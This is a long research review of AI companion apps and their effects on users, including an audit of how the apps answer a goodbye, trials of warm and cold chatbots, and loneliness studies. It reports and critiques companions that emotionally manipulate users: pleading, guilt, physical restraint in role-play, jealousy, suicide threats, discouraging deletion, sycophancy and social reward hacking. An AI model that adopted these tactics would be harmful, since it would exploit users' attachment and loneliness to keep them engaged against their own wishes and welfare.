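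Namvarpour and colleagues suggest basing such a design on affirmative consent, which has to be voluntary, informed, specific, and easy to give and take back. Sexual content would be off until an adult turned it on. Users would state their limits at the start, and the app would remember them. They would also have a safeword, and ideally ordinary software would check for it before the message reached the model, so the model couldn't treat it as part of the scene. A distinctive safeword would let users write "stop" in a story without ending the scene. These rules would be fixed, so training on favorable feedback from other users couldn't remove them.

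The hardest case is a behavior that users want but that also harms them. Suppose a company finds that its companions' constant pleas for reassurance are making some users anxious and keeping them up at night. If it removed the pleas but let these users go back to the old version, they would mourn less but the harm would return, so a lower mourning score would be a bad guide to their welfare. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that attachment to a companion can be beneficial, but that sudden updates make its support seem unreliable and may leave users more anxious about losing it. If the harm is slow, the company could reduce the behavior over several weeks, tell users why, and compare their welfare with that of users whose companions have not changed yet. If users are in immediate danger, it should stop the behavior at once, explain the decision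 the same day, and have people available to talk to those who take it badly.

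## How companion apps respond when a user says goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, depending on the data set, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). After long conversations on some apps, more than half did. The company can tell from a goodbye that a user is about to leave, and can use the chatbot's reply to try to change their mind.

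### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They opened a new conversation, let the companion answer four messages, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. On platforms with many characters, they picked popular ones at random. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative and almost always agreed.

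PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, had none. The 37% average that news reports usually quote excludes Flourish. The researchers grouped the 374 manipulative replies by tactic, identifying six.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
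| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering something to stay for | The character has taken a selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Restraining the user | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
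| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics or more.

The definition of manipulation is broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might ask out of politeness. Even without the replies that suggested the user was leaving too soon, 246 manipulative replies remain, about a quarter of all replies from the other five apps. In 50 of the 374 manipulative replies, the character held the user back or refused permission to leave. The conversations were only a few messages old, so the characters were not reacting to a long relationship.

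### Do the tactics work?

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with a line using one of five tactics from the audit (the experiment left out ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand, so nobody stayed for the money.

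After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. All five tactics increased both figures. The most effective was a hook in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before the user left. People who got this line sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The widely reported "14-fold" rise comes from the increase in messages, which is more than 14 times the neutral figure. That is a large relative effect, but the neutral figure was close to zero, and the hook added an average of only 3.37 messages and 82 seconds.

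Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained Jessie's reply made them feel, and the researchers tested which of these feelings statistically accounted for the extra chatting. Curiosity accounted for much of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests short, irritated replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra chatting, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and a user who has had a companion for two years might feel much more guilt.

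The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered Jessie. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another, told that Jessie existed only for her user, wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

A further experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hook and found that it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People who were more curious also tended to expect more enjoyment from continuing, but the hook raised only average curiosity, from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Average expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without the hook. A company that tracked only how much people enjoyed its companion might therefore not notice a problem.

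### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from an invented company, Companiona. They read a goodbye and the companion's reply, then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would want to quit the app and speak badly of it. They also rated whether the company was liable and whether it deserved a lawsuit. The table shows their answers next to the results for Jessie, which came from different people.

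| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit | Bad word of mouth | Company is liable | Deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
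| Claiming to be hurt | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |

Restraint and claims of hurt did badly on all four measures. Pressing for an answer made people want to quit and complain, while suggesting that they were leaving too soon raised only perceived liability. The hook did not significantly worsen any measure, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. So the tactic that kept people longest was also the safest for a company to use. But people were reporting what they intended to do after a single reply from an imaginary app, which doesn't tell us what someone who has loved a companion for a year would do.

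Recognizing manipulation may offer some protection. Harvard VPAL's later summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

### When the user has said what they want

Companies usually have to guess at users' considered preferences, but a goodbye is unusually direct evidence because the user has just said they want to stop. Every minute the user stays after that still counts as a gain in engagement. One participant answered Jessie's restraint with "Are you threatening me?", and Chai's simplest labeling scheme would have scored Jessie's line as a success.

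Companiona's readers did not seem to like pleading, at least from a companion they didn't know. The invented example at the start of this reference supposed instead that users would rate a pleading companion slightly higher because people like to be missed. If users do dislike pleading, satisfaction and considered preference could both favor letting the user go, and only engagement would favor pleading. The hook is harder for a company to judge, because it extends the conversation without making it less enjoyable.

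People sometimes say goodbye without really wanting to leave. Jessie's users said it because the researchers told them to, and they had no friend waiting for them, though most of those who wrote back insisted on leaving. People also say goodbye hoping someone will stop them. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young people about their AI partners. One woman, angry with hers, told him she was going to bed. He replied "Goodnight", which upset her even more.

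She probably wanted him to notice that she was angry. A companion could acknowledge her anger without using any of the six tactics, for instance by saying that she seems upset and that they can talk now or tomorrow, whichever she prefers. A rule against holding users back would therefore have to judge a reply by what it does rather than by how warm it is. The rule would also need an exception for a goodbye that sounds like a suicide note.

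### Possessive partners and staged quarrels

Long relationships show behavior that a 15-minute chat cannot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on the same interviews, with people from seven countries who had been in love with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used romance apps, and others had used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek.

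One woman, now 21, chose a Character.AI companion that another user had modeled on a character from a book she didn't know. At first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he told her she looked like an idiot and should change out of the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but this frightened her so much that she is scared to try another AI relationship.

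A second Character.AI user had a human boyfriend, whom she began calling "my boy best friend" because her companion was jealous. When she visited her boyfriend's city, the app sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with a person instead. (Whether a company should write jealousy into a character at all is a separate question.)

A student on the app Maoxiang had a companion who played a professor and turned every topic into sex. When she objected, he said that sexuality was part of his nature. In one scene, while she tried to follow his lecture, he kept accusing her of being unfaithful because a male student was sitting next to her. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. Of these cases, hers most directly connects a companion's bad behavior to revenue, though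 it doesn't show that anyone planned the quarrels.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The category also includes much milder behavior. For example, one young man's companion told him to enjoy his day at school and said she wanted to hear about it that evening. This message didn't discourage him from leaving, and it is hard to tell apart from ordinary affection.

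A sample of sixteen volunteers, a few of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how common these responses are. Chen and Hiniker write that companies design companions to hold on to users, but their evidence comes from users and chat histories, not from the companies. In the worst case, which involved a suicide threat, the character's personality came from another user and a book.

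### What made leaving possible

Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companions, and five of those seven later went back. Those who left often did so because something else in their lives had changed. An 18-year-old man no longer felt he needed his companion once his exams were over. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a breakup with a human partner began spending more time with her friends, and deleted the app about two months later. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found similar reasons among teenagers trying to quit Character.AI, who said friends, school, a job or a partner made the app feel less necessary.

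Others left because the companion disappointed them. One woman wanted someone to watch films with, but her companion could only look up what to say about them. Some gave up after the app lost their conversations or the companion's memory failed. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who abandoned their companions after platform changes altered the companions' personalities. One of these users never tried such a relationship again.

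Those who went back mostly did so because they were lonely. One man returned after about a year and said he would need his companions less if he had a more active social life. The student with the jealous professor could not stay away for more than a few days and compared the relationship to taking drugs. Irvine and colleagues treated return visits as evidence that people enjoy a chatbot. These users did get comfort from their companions, but their return reflected their lack of other company just as much.

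A companion can also help someone outgrow it. One woman's Replika gave her pep talks before college, which she says helped her make friends there. It agreed that she should go out and talk to people, but added that until then she always had it. She resorted to shutting her phone in a drawer so that she could study, and she told Chen and Hiniker that she would have liked help limiting her use. When she later decided to delete the app after her exams, its farewell made her doubt her decision.

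### Is the business model to blame?

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness because of how they make money. They adapt the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people stay attached to something that promises a good life but stands in the way of it. A lonely person turns to an app for relief, but the company earns more as that person becomes more dependent. The company can therefore profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

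Muldoon and Parke think this happens in three ways. Constant affirmation can make the app someone's main way of managing their feelings, and so hard to give up. The relationship is unequal, because only the user can be hurt, while the company can change the character or the price whenever it likes. And time with an undemanding partner can replace the practice that human relationships require. They add that companies make these partners more appealing by drawing on stereotypes of docile women and compliant racial minorities, and they criticize Replika for aiming advertisements at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

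They concede that a company has to offer something users value, which partly aligns its interests with theirs, and that not every user is harmed. They leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT because the incentives differ. But clinginess may also have sources other than a business built on romance. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, she asked whether he would stop talking to her once his life got better.

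Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. It's a limited counterexample, though, because Flourish is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive) and sells no premium add-ons. Muldoon and Parke could say that it behaves better because its incentives are better. The other five apps provide better evidence, since Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. A commercial companion app can evidently use these tactics far less than its competitors do.

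Manipulation may also be bad for business. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use. At that rate, the 82 extra seconds from the "one more thing" line are worth less than a tenth of a cent. A company would have to extend almost 15,000 conversations this way to make up for losing one $10 monthly payment. On a flat subscription, the extra seconds add no revenue directly. They would be worth more if they built a habit, or if the app sold advertising, which Ark thinks could raise hourly revenue fivefold.

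But the fear of losing customers protects users only from tactics that they notice and dislike. A company therefore has reason to drop the threats and the messages in which the companion grabs the user's arm, but very little reason to drop the hook. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that tactics people don't recognize as manipulative may be the most harmful, and suggests that regulators define which tactics are acceptable. Karpas reports that most American bills on chatbots deal with disclosure instead.

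Muldoon and Parke are right that companies have an incentive to hold on to users, though the audit suggests that this incentive doesn't determine how an app behaves. They also claim that companions can't meet people's real emotional needs. That is partly a claim about welfare, which the goodbye experiments can't test because they didn't follow anyone after the chat ended.

### Designed, learned or picked up from fiction?

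Nobody outside the companies knows where these replies come from. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish whether developers wrote instructions for the replies or the replies emerged in training. They also do not establish whether the designers know how common the replies are.

A developer could have put an instruction such as "be sad when the user leaves" in the persona's description. Anyone with access to the description could check this. The behavior could also come from training on usage data. The audit gives this explanation only mixed support, because Chai, which publicly described such training in 2023, had the lowest rate of the five. However, Chai's system may have changed by the time of the audit.

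The third possibility is that the model is imitating fiction. Lovers in novels cling to each other when they part, and a model trained on thousands of such scenes may write another when a user says goodbye. The reply with the grabbed arm looks like an example, since it is written as a stage direction in a role-play. On platforms where users write the characters, they may also have asked for a possessive one.

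A company could separate these explanations by testing two versions of its model, one from before any training on usage data and one from after. It would give both the same characters and say goodbye to each a few hundred times. If the earlier version already pleads, the habit came from fiction or from the character's description, and removing the description would show which. If only the later version pleads, training on usage data caused the pleading. Outside researchers can't run this test without access to both versions, but they can repeat the audit to see whether an app's characters still describe grabbing users by the arm after the company has learned that they do.

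## Randomized trials: what users like and how they fare

Measuring how a clingy companion affects someone's life requires a comparison group and several weeks, far longer than the goodbye experiments lasted. Several research teams have now run such trials, and members of one team had earlier explained why a chatbot that people like might still be bad for them.

### When the companion changes what the user wants

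Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, open with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without looking for romance, chatted for hours without breaks and felt "emotionally hijacked". Engineers usually treat a person's goals as given and try to build a system that serves them, but the blogger's goals changed during the conversations. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user influence each other. A long relationship can change what someone wants and how they judge whether they are getting it.

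This complicates any target that relies on asking people, because by the time a user gives a rating in the fourth month, the companion has had four months to influence them. Considered preference has the same weakness. If a companion has gradually made a man less interested in other people, he may say, even after calm reflection, that he is glad of the hours he spent with it.

In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In *social reward hacking*, the system uses social cues, such as flattering users or playing on their attachment, in ways that bring good ratings, personal disclosures or longer conversations but harm users' long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. A model trained on approval can learn to agree with everything,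 and Replika companions have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Kirk and colleagues think the unintended cases may be the most worrying, because people can learn to recognize a scammer.

They describe three dilemmas, each a conflict within one person. A companion can give its user what he wants now or challenge him for his long-term good. It can help him make decisions, but people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and it is hard to tell a genuine change of mind from undue influence. It can comfort him when he is lonely, but if it never disagrees with him, he may get worse at living with people who do.

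The paper doesn't specify how to weigh a user's interests tonight against their interests next year, so a company can't use it to decide which reply to send. But it does imply that people's approval of a single conversation may be a poor guide to how much they benefit from many such conversations. Researchers can test this.

### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with a model whose warmth they could turn up or down. They used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a trait such as friendliness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers can add that direction while the model is running:

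new activity = ordinary activity + λ × *v*,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. A positive λ strengthens the trait, a negative λ reverses it, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

To find *v*, the researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The warm replies used humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of caring about the user. Let *d* be +1 when the vector is added and −1 when it is subtracted, and let G(*r*) be the logarithm of how many times likelier this makes a reply *r*. Training looked for the *v* that gave the lowest average value of

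−log σ(*d* × β × [G(warm) − G(cold)]),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its original behavior. The value is low if adding the vector favors the warm reply and subtracting it favors the cold one.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because a participant might have talked an instructed model out of its role. In simulations, users asked the model partway through a conversation to behave like a close friend or like a tool. Models following written instructions changed a great deal, while steered models hardly changed.

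The vector affected sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as well as warmth. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the apparent effects of warmth may come from sycophancy.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. They talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to either emotional topics or British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

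### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep wanting to play after he has stopped enjoying it. Ratings measure liking, while engagement is closer to wanting.

Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week. They filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before the trial and at the end. The table compares participants given either of the two warm doses with those given either of the two cold ones.

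| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| *Points on a 100-point scale* | |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Sees the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
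| *Standard deviations* | |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The averages don't show that the preference for warm models shrank over time. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm models and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. A company that trains on ratings of first conversations, as developers commonly do, would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

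Sadness at the end of each week, which the researchers call separation distress, instead rose by about 2 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model, so it may reflect that expected loss more than a steadily growing bond. People also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with good human relationships, in which excitement also fades but mutual understanding grows.

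Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. People liked the warmest model less, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed excessive for a machine. A company that adjusted its chatbot to maximize ratings would therefore end up close to the level of warmth that made people most attached. The industry may already be moving toward that level. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28.

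At the end, participants learned that the servers would be shut down and could either leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left. But participants were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that model felt worse about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

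For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose, which the paper describes as a signal of dependency. This pattern was more common with warm models, with one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one. Combining a warm model with emotional topics, which is closest to how people use a companion, produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a cold model and policy topics.

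"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The classification uses only the direction of each person's two trend lines, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as a case. The trial also measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad. People could be counted without finding it hard to stop or losing anything by continuing. The trial shows that liking and wanting can move in opposite directions within a month, which matters for anyone training a model on either, but it doesn't show that 23% of people became dependent.

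It also provides some evidence for the idea behind socioaffective alignment. A month with a warm model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. People often want more of what they enjoy, and participants found the warm models somewhat more engaging even at the end, so this needn't be manipulation. But a company still has reason to ask users what they want from a companion before they start, and to keep the answer, because after a month the companion will already have affected what they want.

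People who had talked with warm models also rated AI about 5 points higher on whether it is really conscious, although most still doubted it. Some of the warm models' replies claimed experiences that no language model has had, so a companion can evidently mislead people about its nature without denying that it is an AI. Among people whose model kept no memory between days, those with a warm model were more likely to think it remembered them.

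### No measurable effect on health

The warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, they had no detectable effect on psychological health. For emotional health, the trial was large enough to give a narrow 95% confidence interval, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm from a month of extra warmth was probably very small.

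People who discussed their feelings every day ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. But compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off, and those who discussed policy were a little better off. The gap therefore doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations took up time people could have used better. The comparison with the one-session group is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

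The invented example assumed that the two replies differed in their effect on welfare. If they don't, the reply with the better rating wins no matter how much weight welfare gets. Based on these results, a company could defend a moderately warm chatbot by saying that people enjoy it and it does them no measurable harm. The case against it would have to rest on users' growing attachment, or on harm to a minority that doesn't show up in the average.

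### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI varied the form of the conversation instead. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics, or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

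People assigned to the engaging voice talked longer than those assigned to text, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that these advantages faded with heavier use. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

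The earlier result was already open to doubt because the analysis compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, even though the voices themselves made people talk longer. At six minutes a day, for example, it compared average users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment.

Whichever condition they were assigned to, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent at the end of the month, and showed more problematic use. The differences were small after adjustment for people's scores at the start, but this is the result that survived revision.

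But participants chose how many extra minutes to spend with ChatGPT. Suppose a participant's partner leaves her in the second week. She may talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier, and adjusting for how lonely she was before the breakup won't account for its effect on both. Loneliness could also lead people to use the chatbot more, and that use could then keep them from their friends.

Participants randomly assigned the engaging voice spent almost two minutes a day longer than those assigned text, with no detectable difference in any outcome. If extra minutes did a lot of harm, the trial might have detected some of it. But two minutes is a small increase, and speaking differs from typing in other ways, so the result doesn't show that heavy use is safe. Even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a third of the 93 minutes that Claypool reports for Character.AI.

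Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the change could have come from the time of year.

Exploratory analyses in the first version produced two more findings relevant to companions. People given a voice of the opposite sex were lonelier and more dependent at the end than others. This is the closest the trial came to studying romance, but the researchers made many such comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. Automated checks also flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of text messages. Fang and colleagues think the voice may sometimes have cut in before people had finished speaking. That is annoying, but very different from a companion continuing a sex scene after a user says no.

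### Do companions reduce loneliness?

The most favorable evidence covers a shorter period. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot every day for a week and asked how lonely they felt before and after each conversation. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and was about 7.6 points lower after it, a bigger drop than participants had predicted. Loneliness also declined gradually from day to day, but it did in a control group too. The researchers suggest that being asked the daily questions may have been enough to make people feel cared for.

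A conversation with a chatbot can therefore make someone feel less lonely for a while, which has some value, especially late at night. But two trials that lasted longer than a week found no reduction in loneliness after a few weeks.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied they were with their friendships, family and community. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

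After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be good news. However, participants were asked only whether they wanted support, company or someone to talk to "right now", and some may have wanted these from Replika.

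People's beliefs about the chatbot's effect on them also differed from their questionnaire results. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but their social health scores were no better than anyone else's. Perhaps the scale was too coarse to detect a real improvement. If not, a company that asks users whether its companion has been good for them will get answers that partly reflect how human it seems.

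Replika was not especially hard to give up. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents assigned to Replika had kept using it, compared with 62% of those assigned to a word game. This is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion becomes dependent on it. But the researchers had paid people to use Replika, and dependence is more likely among those who seek a companion out.

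*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a human became less lonely (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026), and Sam did no better than the journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal friend and expected it to help about as much as the other student.

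One explanation is that people want to be known by somebody. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking with a chatbot doesn't make people feel known, and so creates no meaningful connection. The British participants felt more understood by a warm model than by a cold one, which suggests that a chatbot can provide some of that feeling, but it faded over the weeks. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also become a friend to have lunch with.

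First-semester students are surrounded by strangers who want friends, so an evening spent with a chatbot could be a waste for them. An 85-year-old widow who wants company in the evenings may have nobody to text. Her realistic alternative may be television, and the same chatbot could be an improvement on that.

In *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, Shi (2026) worries that a companion that is always patient will make human company seem like too much effort to older users. Shi proposes "bounded alignment", in which designers deliberately limit the companion, for example by making it unavailable at some hours so that users have to look for support elsewhere. But Shi also notes that companions are most valuable when no one else is available, such as late at night, and that users can experience a referral to friends or family as rejection. A closing time would help users who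 have friends to call but could hurt those who don't. Shi argues for the proposal without testing it, and a trial could do so by giving some users a closing time that they had agreed to in advance.

### A year on Character.AI

No trial has lasted long enough to show whether a companion gradually displaces other people, and the best evidence on that is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and also to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Those with heavier use at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start.

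The indirect associations between early use and later well-being were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues think chatbot use lowers well-being mainly by replacing time with people. Their data fit that explanation but can't show which changed first, because they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might have lost her friends first and turned to Character.AI afterward. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

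Still, heavy use is linked to lower well-being both here and in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which involved different people using a different product. Whatever the cause, heavy use is a sign that a user may be doing badly, and a company could treat it as a reason to ask how they are.

### None of these trials tested a lover

None of the trials tested an erotic or openly romantic product. The British participants discussed their feelings or public policy with a research model, the MIT and OpenAI participants used ChatGPT, and Sam acted as a friend. Replika came closest, but it has sold its romantic settings by subscription and the participants didn't have to pay, so most of them probably had a friendly companion. Even in the Character.AI survey, fewer than 4% of continuing users (about 12 people) described a romantic or intimate relationship with a chatbot.

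The finding most likely to carry over to sexual and romantic companions is that first impressions exaggerate lasting appeal. Novelty wears off in most pleasures, including human romance, so a company that selects replies by users' first-evening reactions will probably overestimate their lasting appeal, whether the product is an AI girlfriend or an assistant. The size of the effect could be quite different, since sexual content may lose its appeal faster than conversation, or users may keep it fresh by writing new scenes and characters.

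The finding of no effect on health applies less well to romantic companions. Someone in love with a companion may spend two hours a day with it instead of ten minutes, so it could do more harm and more good. The trials recruited ordinary adults or students, not people who had chosen an AI partner, and paid at least some of them to continue. They measured loneliness and mood but not sexual satisfaction, shame, jealousy or the effect on a spouse. They lasted a month at most, while some people who lost their Replika partners in 2023 had considered themselves married to them.

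A better trial would recruit people who have already decided to sign up for a romantic companion. The researchers could let half start immediately and ask the other half to wait three months. This would show how a companion helps or harms people who want one. To learn which design is best, they could then randomly vary one feature, such as whether the companion says it misses the user, and follow everyone for a year. They should decide beforehand to report results separately for people who were isolated at the start, since they might gain the most and also find it hardest to stop.

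Some people would refuse to wait or would download a rival app, so the comparison would be imperfect. The trial would also need informed consent and independent researchers who could publish unfavorable results. In other respects, a companion company is better placed than a university to run it. Chai, for example, could give the groups in its live tests a loneliness questionnaire and repeat it six months later, including with users who had left.

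## People in love with ChatGPT and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Participants in the trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Many people who fell in love with one on their own gather on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. The chatbot is usually ChatGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI never sold as a partner. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui et al., 2026) draws on 41,867 posts and comments from the forum, a survey of people in close relationships with chatbots, and long interviews with 13 such people. The survey drew 502 responses, but the researchers kept only 43 because so many were spam or implausible.

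### How the relationships began

None of the 13 users had meant to start a romance. They had wanted help with job applications, problems at work or a piece of fiction, and the conversations gradually became personal. Sometimes the chatbot started the romance by confessing feelings or suddenly calling the user "wife" or "husband". OpenAI may not have designed this, since a model can learn it from love stories.

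The relationships had lasted between 4 and 28 months. Participants said they felt less lonely, managed their emotions better, worked through old traumas and could talk without fear of judgment. One participant, a practicing family therapist with a husband, called the AI relationship the most healing they had ever had. They knew their AI partner didn't love them back and saw no problem in loving it anyway. Another participant's husband had asked them to end the AI relationship. The participant told him that it was a different kind of love and took nothing away from him.

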